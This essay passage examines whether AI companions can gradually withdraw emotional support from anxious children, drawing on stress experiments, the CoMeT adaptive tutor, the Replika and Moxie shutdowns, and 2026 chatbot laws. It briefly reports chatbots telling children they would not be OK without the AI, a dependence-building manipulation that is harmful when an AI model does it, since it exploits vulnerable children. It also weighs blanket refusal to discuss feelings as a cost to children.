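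It may also matter whether the child believes a person is there. In *Virtual social support buffers stress response*, Kothgassner, Goreis and colleagues (2019) gave 56 people either no support before the Trier test or support from a real person, a virtual figure they thought a human controlled, or a virtual figure run by a computer. The virtual figure worked as well as a real person when people thought a human controlled it. People supported by the computer-run figure had faster heart rates and more worry than those two groups, as did people with no support.

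Hu (2026), in *Emotional Support through AI*, got a different result with 279 people. Everyone vented to an AI, but some believed a human was helping to write the replies. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts whatever people believed. Chatbots improved greatly between the two experiments, which might explain the difference. Or belief may matter more just before a frightening speech than when someone is complaining about a problem.

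Other experiments suggest that a helper need not be in the same room. Kambara, Mitsuishi and Harada (2024), in *Does the presence of a friend reduce cardiovascular response to stress*, found that one measure of students' blood pressure recovered better after a stressful task with a friend, either in the room or on a video call, than alone. In research at the University of Würzburg, people sweated less in response to frightening screams when another person was present, but the effect was weaker for socially anxious people, according to idw's *Virtual Companions for Real Fears* (2025). MEDICA's *Virtual companions reduce anxiety when perceived as social partners* (2025) reports that in virtual reality, even a wooden mannequin reduced stress if people saw it as a supportive companion.

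Touch is harder to replace. *Romantic partner embraces reduce cortisol release after acute stress induction in women* describes an earlier experiment in which women's cortisol and heart rate fell only if their partners had massaged their shoulders; talking did not have this effect. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, note that some physical co-regulation depends on contact, as when a parent's skin steadies a newborn's temperature and heartbeat. A soft robot might replace part of this, but the evidence is poor. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pooled six trials on stress and pain, and the average effect likely lay between about half a standard deviation worse and one and a half better.

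A caregiver's physical presence matters less for older children. *The Development of Stress Reactivity and Regulation in Children and Adolescents* reports that a parent's help in preparing a speech lowers cortisol during childhood but stops doing so as puberty progresses. A best friend's help doesn't lower it either. So a chatbot's lack of a body is probably a greater drawback for an 8-year-old than for a 15-year-old. The same review notes that adults also teach children how to judge threats and cope with them, which a chatbot could do with words alone.

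Because the chatbot has no body, it might settle the girl's thoughts while her heart keeps racing. She would then still have a chance to practise calming herself, which a hug might have taken away, but she would miss a kind of comfort that helps children. All of these experiments measured people's stress during or soon after support, so they can't show which kind of comfort leaves a child better able to cope later.

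### Spectacles for fear

A defender of AI companions could object that none of this matters if the helper is always available. Nobody tells a short-sighted child to practise seeing without her glasses, and few adults do long division by hand. Pea's idea of distributed intelligence fits this view.

Research on human bonds also gives the objection some support. Khan and Blagrove describe social baseline theory, which holds that the brain expects trusted people to be nearby and treats being alone as an extra burden. If so, nobody regulates emotion entirely alone, and it would be unfair to expect a child who uses a chatbot to do so. Even a mature adult might call her sister for comfort after a frightening day.

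But spectacles are a poor comparison. Short sight doesn't improve with practice, whereas fear often fades when a child faces it. She can wear spectacles in an exam, where she can't use her phone. If she breaks them, any optician can make another pair, but someone attached to a companion may not accept a substitute. Khan and Blagrove mention bomb-disposal operators who wanted their own damaged robot repaired rather than replaced with an identical one.

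A calculator is a closer match, since people can learn arithmetic. But losing a calculator doesn't create new arithmetic problems, whereas losing a companion can itself be upsetting, so a child may face new distress just when she has lost her usual way of handling it. According to social baseline theory, people's bodies adjust to having a partner who will be there, which suggests that this could be serious. The objection therefore works only if the helper stays.

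### When the companion disappeared

Some AI companions have been discontinued. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. It made Moxie, a talking robot costing about $800 that was meant to help children aged 5 to 10 with social and emotional skills. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so families faced losing most of its functions. Parents posted videos of their children crying at the news. Embodied later offered software that let some owners run the robot from a home computer.

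Those videos show that some children were sad, but not whether they found it harder to calm down a month later. Parents are also more likely to film a child who cries than one who shrugs.

Researchers have studied Replika, a companion app used mainly by adults, more closely. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic role-play, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. De Freitas summarises an analysis of Reddit posts from before and after the change, which found that users later wrote with more sadness and more signs of poor mental health, and more often described the companion's personality as lost. The reaction was stronger than when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. After both changes, people who had called the chatbot a partner were more likely to show poor mental health and to long for the old version.

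In surveys by the same researchers, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. Users who post on Reddit are probably among the most upset. Replika also still answered its users after the change. The users' distress shows what it is like to lose a relationship, which is different from being unable to calm down without help.

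The clearest case involving teenagers is Character.AI. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit further. This was a kind of fading, but it followed a fixed schedule, like that of the printed science journals, and did not depend on how well each teenager was coping. No published study appears to have measured these users' anxiety before and after the change.

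So these cases show that the helper may not always be there, but they don't show that its users had lost the ability to calm themselves. They also suggest that what a child would lose depends on what she valued. If the girl only wants something to guide her breathing, she can open another chatbot within a minute, but a child who has told one character her fears every night for a year may not want a different one.

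## Could an AI companion withdraw its help as a child grows more able?

An AI companion could give a child less help as she copes better. Character.AI instead cut its teenage users' hours on a fixed schedule, whether or not each teenager was ready. No published system appears to reduce its help as a child gets better at managing anxiety, but researchers in Singapore and China have built a tutor that adjusts its help in a similar way for adults learning to program.

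### A tutor that steps up and drops back

*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI tutors. Each of 131 adults did three short tasks in the programming language Python, such as working out bus fares, with a different tutor for each task. The tutors ran on the same AI model and differed only in their instructions. One answered questions and wrote code whenever the learner asked. Another only asked questions. The third, a contingent tutor called CoMeT, asked questions first, gave more help if the learner didn't use what it had offered, and gave less as soon as the learner did.

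Each task depended on a few decisions, such as whether a bus ride at exactly 9:00 counts as peak time. When a learner got stuck on one, the contingent tutor had four levels of help:

1. It named the decision and pointed to where the learner could find the answer.
2. It asked the same question again with a specific hint.
3. It worked through a smaller problem of the same kind and asked the learner to apply the reasoning.
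4. It made that one decision itself, explained why, and moved on.

The rule for moving between levels is short:

- next level = 1, if the learner used the help
- next level = current level + 1, if the tutor gave help and the learner did not use it
- next level = current level, in any other case

If a learner ignores the first question and the hint but then uses the worked example, the tutor's help rises from level 1 to 2 to 3, then drops back to 1. Hou and colleagues call this drop fading. Under the definitions used so far, it is contingency rather than fading. Each person used the tutor for only one task, so the tutor could not reduce its help over weeks.

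| | Answered on request | Only asked questions | Contingent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the tutor surrendered the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work in the learner's file | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Complete programs the tutor wrote in the chat, per session | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Learner's effort (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Learner's frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

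The contingent tutor wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the tutor that answered on request. The 6.1% doesn't reflect this because, for the contingent and question-only tutors, "surrendered" covers only sessions in which the tutor gave way after the learner gave up or used up a set number of rounds. The main difference was that learners had to work on the decisions before the contingent tutor wrote the code. They reported more effort with it than with the tutor that answered on request, and less frustration than with the one that only asked questions.

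The study lasted one sitting and didn't test people later without the tutor, so nobody knows whether they learned more from it. Its results also cover only the 131 people who completed all three tasks, out of 162 who started. In the large repeat of the 1978 block-building experiment, contingent help taught three-year-olds no better than other methods. CoMeT is therefore evidence that software can follow such a rule, but not that the rule helps people learn.

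### A ladder for the night before a test

A similar ladder for the eleven-year-old girl might look like this. It is an illustration that no one has tested on a child.

| Level | What the companion does | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what helped last time she felt like this | Remember a method, choose it and use it |
| 2 | Suggests slow breathing or writing the worry down | Choose one and use it |
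| 3 | Asks what she would tell a friend with the same fear | Apply her own advice |
| 4 | Guides her through the breathing, step by step | Breathe |
| 5 | Comforts her fully and suggests waking her father | Very little |

Suppose that in January she can't remember anything that helped (level 1), rejects both suggestions (level 2) and has no advice for a friend (level 3), but follows the breathing at level 4. The companion then returns to level 1 and asks what she will do if she wakes at three. In March she picks the breathing at level 2, and by June she answers the first question and puts the phone down. The companion still starts at level 1 every evening, but she now needs one step instead of four. Its help therefore fades if the child improves, and nobody has to set a schedule.

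The companion can't reduce its help below level 1, though. If she still needs a prompt on her phone to recall what helped last time, the phone may have become a safety signal, and she may not cope at a camp that bans phones. She has to take the last step without the companion. For example, she could agree one afternoon that on the next test night she'll try to settle by herself for ten minutes before writing to it. On the weak reading of the practice argument, she needs to do this only on some nights.

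The ladder also gives the child more comfort when she seems to be doing worse. Hou and colleagues admit that learners could pretend to give up in order to get an answer, and that they can't tell pretence from real defeat in their records. A frightened child has a stronger motive to pretend, because comfort is what she wants. She could learn to say straight away that nothing works, much as a toddler may learn that screaming brings a cartoon. One precaution would be for the higher levels to offer more company and guidance but never a promise that she will pass, because in the experiments on fear, promises of safety were the kind of comfort most likely to keep the fear going.

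If a child is panicking or talks about hurting herself, the companion should direct her to a person at once, without making her work through steps first. Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, suggest that an AI tutor stop and hand over to the teacher when a pupil stays stuck or becomes too frustrated. At home, a parent could take the teacher's role. Families may disagree about when the companion should involve an adult. In interviews by Yu and colleagues, developmental psychology experts wanted companions to alert adults only in a crisis, while parents wanted to hear about a wider range of sensitive topics.

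Children may also refuse to use such a companion. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions when they had the option. In another study they cite, pupils whose tutor only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing altogether. The girl can instead open a chatbot that comforts her immediately. She will probably keep using a companion that makes her work only if the questions are short and she can see that help will come.

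### How would it know that she had coped?

A chatbot has only what the learner types, whereas a person sitting beside the learner can see an attempt succeed. CoMeT's learners often didn't answer the tutor's questions. The learner's next message settled the difficulty in 37.0% of cases after the tutor's first question about a decision, but in only 21.8% after the third.

The tutor therefore had to guess whether the learner was coping. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions when it had judged that the learner was and dropped back to level 1. The learner had answered the tutor's question on only 282 of them. On the others, people had pasted in a plan, said they were fine, asked for the code or written about something else.

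To see whether dropping back had been a mistake, the researchers measured the share of decisions still open at that point that the tutor later had to make itself. The share was 30.3% after a learner had explained a decision, 20.4% after a brief claim to be fine, and 65.0% after the learner had written about a different decision. Whether the message was about the right decision seemed to matter more than how detailed it was. However, the 65.0% comes from only 20 open decisions, and the gap was much smaller when the researchers compared all the messages that were off the point with all those on it (40.3% against 28.8%).

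This lesson may not carry over to fear. If the girl types "ok im fine, night", her reply is on topic, but she may be calm, tired of the questions, or hiding the phone because her father has come in. CoMeT could check that a program worked without relying on the learner's word, by running it against prepared tests, but the companion has no such test for whether the girl is calm.

Telling a child who has settled from one who has given up could well be harder than spotting danger. Even the best available safety filter missed about one in three risky conversations between young people and AI in a study cited by Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*.

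The companion could get better evidence by asking her the next day how it went. If she had agreed to try ten minutes alone, that would be a small test of withdrawing help, though the result would depend on her honesty and memory. A parent who knew about the plan could ask her instead.

### Remembering from January to June

Woollaston and colleagues write that it is hard to tell when and how to withdraw help, a "fading problem" that human teachers share with AI. They want systems that can distinguish finishing a task from mastering it. The girl may calm down after a single question on three easy nights and still panic before the end-of-year exam. To judge her progress, a helper would need to know how frightened she was each time, as well as how much help she used.

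The record could be one line per bad night, noting what scared her, which level she reached and what worked, which would fill a page or two in a year. Any chatbot that stores past conversations could keep it. But a company would then hold a record of a child's fears, and she would lose it if she changed apps or the service closed.

She could keep the list herself, on a card by her bed. The companion would then first ask her to check the card, and after a while she might read it without being asked. Woollaston and colleagues cite research suggesting that designers should worry less about removing support and more about teaching students to regulate their own use of AI. For the girl, that would mean deciding when a night is bad enough to write to the companion. If she can do that well, she can fade its help herself. A 15-year-old could plausibly learn this, but a 7-year-old would need a parent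 to decide for her.

### A companion that cools down

In *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026) propose training chatbots to sympathise less. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies. Jiao and colleagues argue that adult raters prefer replies that sympathise with an anxious teenager to replies that question the anxious thought, so chatbots learn to sympathise. They cite no study that tests this preference, though other experiments have found that people trust an agreeable AI more.

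Their "Stoic Architecture" has three parts. The first is a penalty, during training, for replies that mirror the child's emotion:

R_stoic(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) − λ × max(0, sim(E(x), E(y)) − τ)

Here x is the child's message, y is the reply, and R_helpful is the usual helpfulness score. E turns a text into numbers that represent its emotional tone, and sim measures how alike two tones are, up to a maximum of 1. If the likeness exceeds a threshold, τ, the reply loses λ points multiplied by the excess. Jiao and colleagues suggest 0.3 for τ and 0.1 for λ, so a reply with a likeness of 0.8 would lose 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05 points. The largest possible loss is 0.07. They don't specify the scale of the helpfulness score, so it's unclear whether that is enough to change the chatbot's behaviour.

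The penalty may also fall on the wrong replies, because comparing tone doesn't distinguish sympathy from a promise of safety. "That sounds really frightening" would probably lose points for having much the same tone as a frightened message, while the cheerful "You'll definitely pass!" probably wouldn't. Yet parents in SPACE, the treatment that reduces accommodation, learn to acknowledge a child's fear and to stop promising that all will be well.

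The second part avoids this problem by judging what a reply does. Another AI model would compare pairs of replies and choose the one that better follows two principles from cognitive behavioural therapy. The first is that a reply should separate feelings from facts, for instance by asking a teenager what evidence he has that everyone hates him. The second is that it should help him solve the problem himself, by asking what he has already tried before it comforts him. This second question is close to level 1 of the girl's ladder and is the most promising piece of the proposal.

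The third part is a switch controlled by a classifier, which would estimate from each message how upset the child is, on a scale from 0 to 1, using signs such as catastrophic language and repeated requests for reassurance. If the score was above a threshold, the chatbot would avoid emotional adjectives, base its statements on evidence and stop giving unconditional validation. Otherwise it would be as warm as usual.

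This switch conflicts with contingency. A very upset child is failing to regulate her fear, so she should get more help, but the chatbot would become less warm at that point. The studies of parents also give reason to doubt the switch, since a sensitive response seemed to matter most when a baby was really distressed.

A chatbot can be less warm without being less helpful. It can guide a child through slow breathing in a neutral voice, and if it gave her more guidance as it became cooler, its help would still be contingent. But the proposed switch only removes things from the reply. It also responds to how upset the child is that night, not to how able she has become. A girl who has settled by herself for a month and then has one terrible night would get the same cool replies as a girl who has never managed alone. Jiao and colleagues do want to measure whether help shrinks as users become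 more able, but the switch doesn't use that measurement.

They also acknowledge that children may feel rejected and move to a more flattering chatbot. A chatbot trained to be neutral could miss real distress and respond coldly to trauma or self-harm, so they say it must switch to calming the child in a crisis. They note that stoicism and confronting people with facts come from Western traditions and may not suit families who value harmony and validation.

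The crisis exception is necessary, but a child who wants comfort could learn from it to sound desperate. The chatbot is warm when she is calm, cool when she is upset, and soothing again when she is desperate.

Nobody has tested any of this. Jiao and colleagues plan to have experts rate 500 pairs of replies, then use simulated users, and finally ask adolescents how the friction feels. Their best idea for a test, in their closing recommendations, amounts to a withdrawal test. They would call a model for young people state of the art only if its users could solve problems at least as well once the AI was gone.

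### What companies and laws require in December 2026

Most existing rules limit how long children can use a chatbot, who may use it, or what it may do and say.

| Rule | Main limits for users under 18 | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual material | Time and content |
| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | One hour at a time and two hours a day, with memory and notifications off, unless a parent changes this | Time, features and content |
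| New York's law, from January 2027 | No simulated relationships or flattery, and no use of personal matters from earlier sessions | Features and content |
| China's measures, in force since July 2026 | No virtual relatives or romantic partners; parental consent under 14 | Access and content |
| Australia's industry codes, in force since March 2026 | Protection from sexual and self-harm material, with age checks | Access and content |
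| Character.AI's policy, since November 2025 | No open-ended chat | Access |
| OpenAI's principles and parental controls, from late 2025 | Encouragement to seek support offline; hours that parents can block | Content and time |

None of these provisions requires a chatbot to do less for a child as she becomes more able. The laws mostly respond to more urgent dangers. In *A Victory for Children*, Senator Steve Padilla's office says Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 and whose death the office blames on ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, say China's draft rules were aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. The final version bars content that could trigger extreme emotional responses in minors, according to China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026).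 A chatbot that calms a girl down every night would not obviously break that rule.

Limits on hours barely affect her. She is asleep twenty minutes after she first writes, so she never sees the three-hour reminder in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), and she could write every night without reaching two hours. A limit on the time of day would affect her more. If a parent uses OpenAI's controls to block ChatGPT after nine at night, the effect is the same as leaving the phone in the kitchen, which may be all the weak reading requires.

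Adam's Law comes closest to addressing the practice argument. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". Chatbots also may not discourage children from taking breaks or suggest that they need to come back often. These provisions target messages like those some Australian children reported, which told them they wouldn't be OK without the AI. But a chatbot can comfort a child fully every night without encouraging her to rely on it.

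Some of the rules would also make fading harder. Adam's Law turns off memory of past conversations by default, but a parent can turn it on, and the law makes an exception for information that a company needs to keep a child safe. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is stricter. It bars a chatbot from using anything about a minor's well-being or personal life that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago, and it gives parents no way to allow this. Under it, the companion could not remind the girl in June that slow breathing had worked in January. It also could not open a conversation by asking how she had felt the night before, because the law bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions.

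Legislators had good reason for this, since a child is likely to become attached to a chatbot that remembers her secrets and asks after her feelings. The ladder can also work without the chatbot remembering anything, because it starts at the bottom each evening and she can keep the card herself. So New York's law rules out a companion that tracks her progress, but it probably allows one that asks before it soothes.

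Adam's Law is another obstacle because it requires companies to prevent a chatbot from trying to treat a child's mental health unless it is a regulated medical device. Helping a child with ordinary nerves remember her breathing exercises probably doesn't count as treatment, but a months-long programme for children with anxiety disorders might, even though they are the children whom constant reassurance is most likely to harm.

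### Should companies keep children out altogether?

Excluding everyone under 18 is the simplest policy, and California's law makes it attractive to companies. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company escapes most of the new duties if it identifies minors and keeps them out. It must still check ages and publish how it does so, but it doesn't have to assess the risks of harm to children, provide parental controls or undergo safety audits.

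The case for excluding children from AI companions starts with the lack of testing. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of AI and young people and found that researchers had built few of the protections they proposed and evaluated even fewer. Nobody has shown that a companion can gradually withdraw its help from an anxious child, judge her progress from text, or avoid becoming a safety signal. Until someone does, excluding children preserves all their chances to practise managing anxiety, and most have a parent or friend to turn to. Exclusion also removes the company's motive to keep them coming back.

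Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supports a narrower approach, banning features that simulate companionship while letting children keep using chatbots for other things. New York has adopted this approach.

Industry groups object even to that. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that New York's restrictions would effectively end tutoring that adapts to each pupil, and could push minors towards foreign or underground companions beyond regulators' reach. It represents companies that would have to comply, so it has an interest in predicting bad results. But some users of restricted services do move elsewhere, and a child who does so in secret is harder for her parents to help. Saha and colleagues also cite earlier online safety research for the argument that restrictive approaches undermine young people's autonomy and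 trust.

Keeping children off companion apps would also fail to prevent most of the behaviour that worries critics, because most children who confide in AI use an assistant such as ChatGPT. To prevent it, companies would have to keep children off assistants too, or make the assistants refuse to discuss feelings. A girl with no responsive adult at home would then lose the one helper that might have taught her a method for managing her anxiety.

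An age limit also takes no account of what a child can do. A girl barred from using a companion until she turns 18 could then have one that soothes her without limit, perhaps just as she leaves home. A gradual approach would suit development better. It could keep simulated friends away from young children, let older ones use an assistant that asks what they have tried before it comforts them, and give teenagers more control as they approach 18. An eleven-year-old loses little by being kept off companion apps if her father is nearby. The case for excluding a 15-year-old who wants help choosing between two ways of calming down is weaker, because she will soon have to manage her own use of these products.
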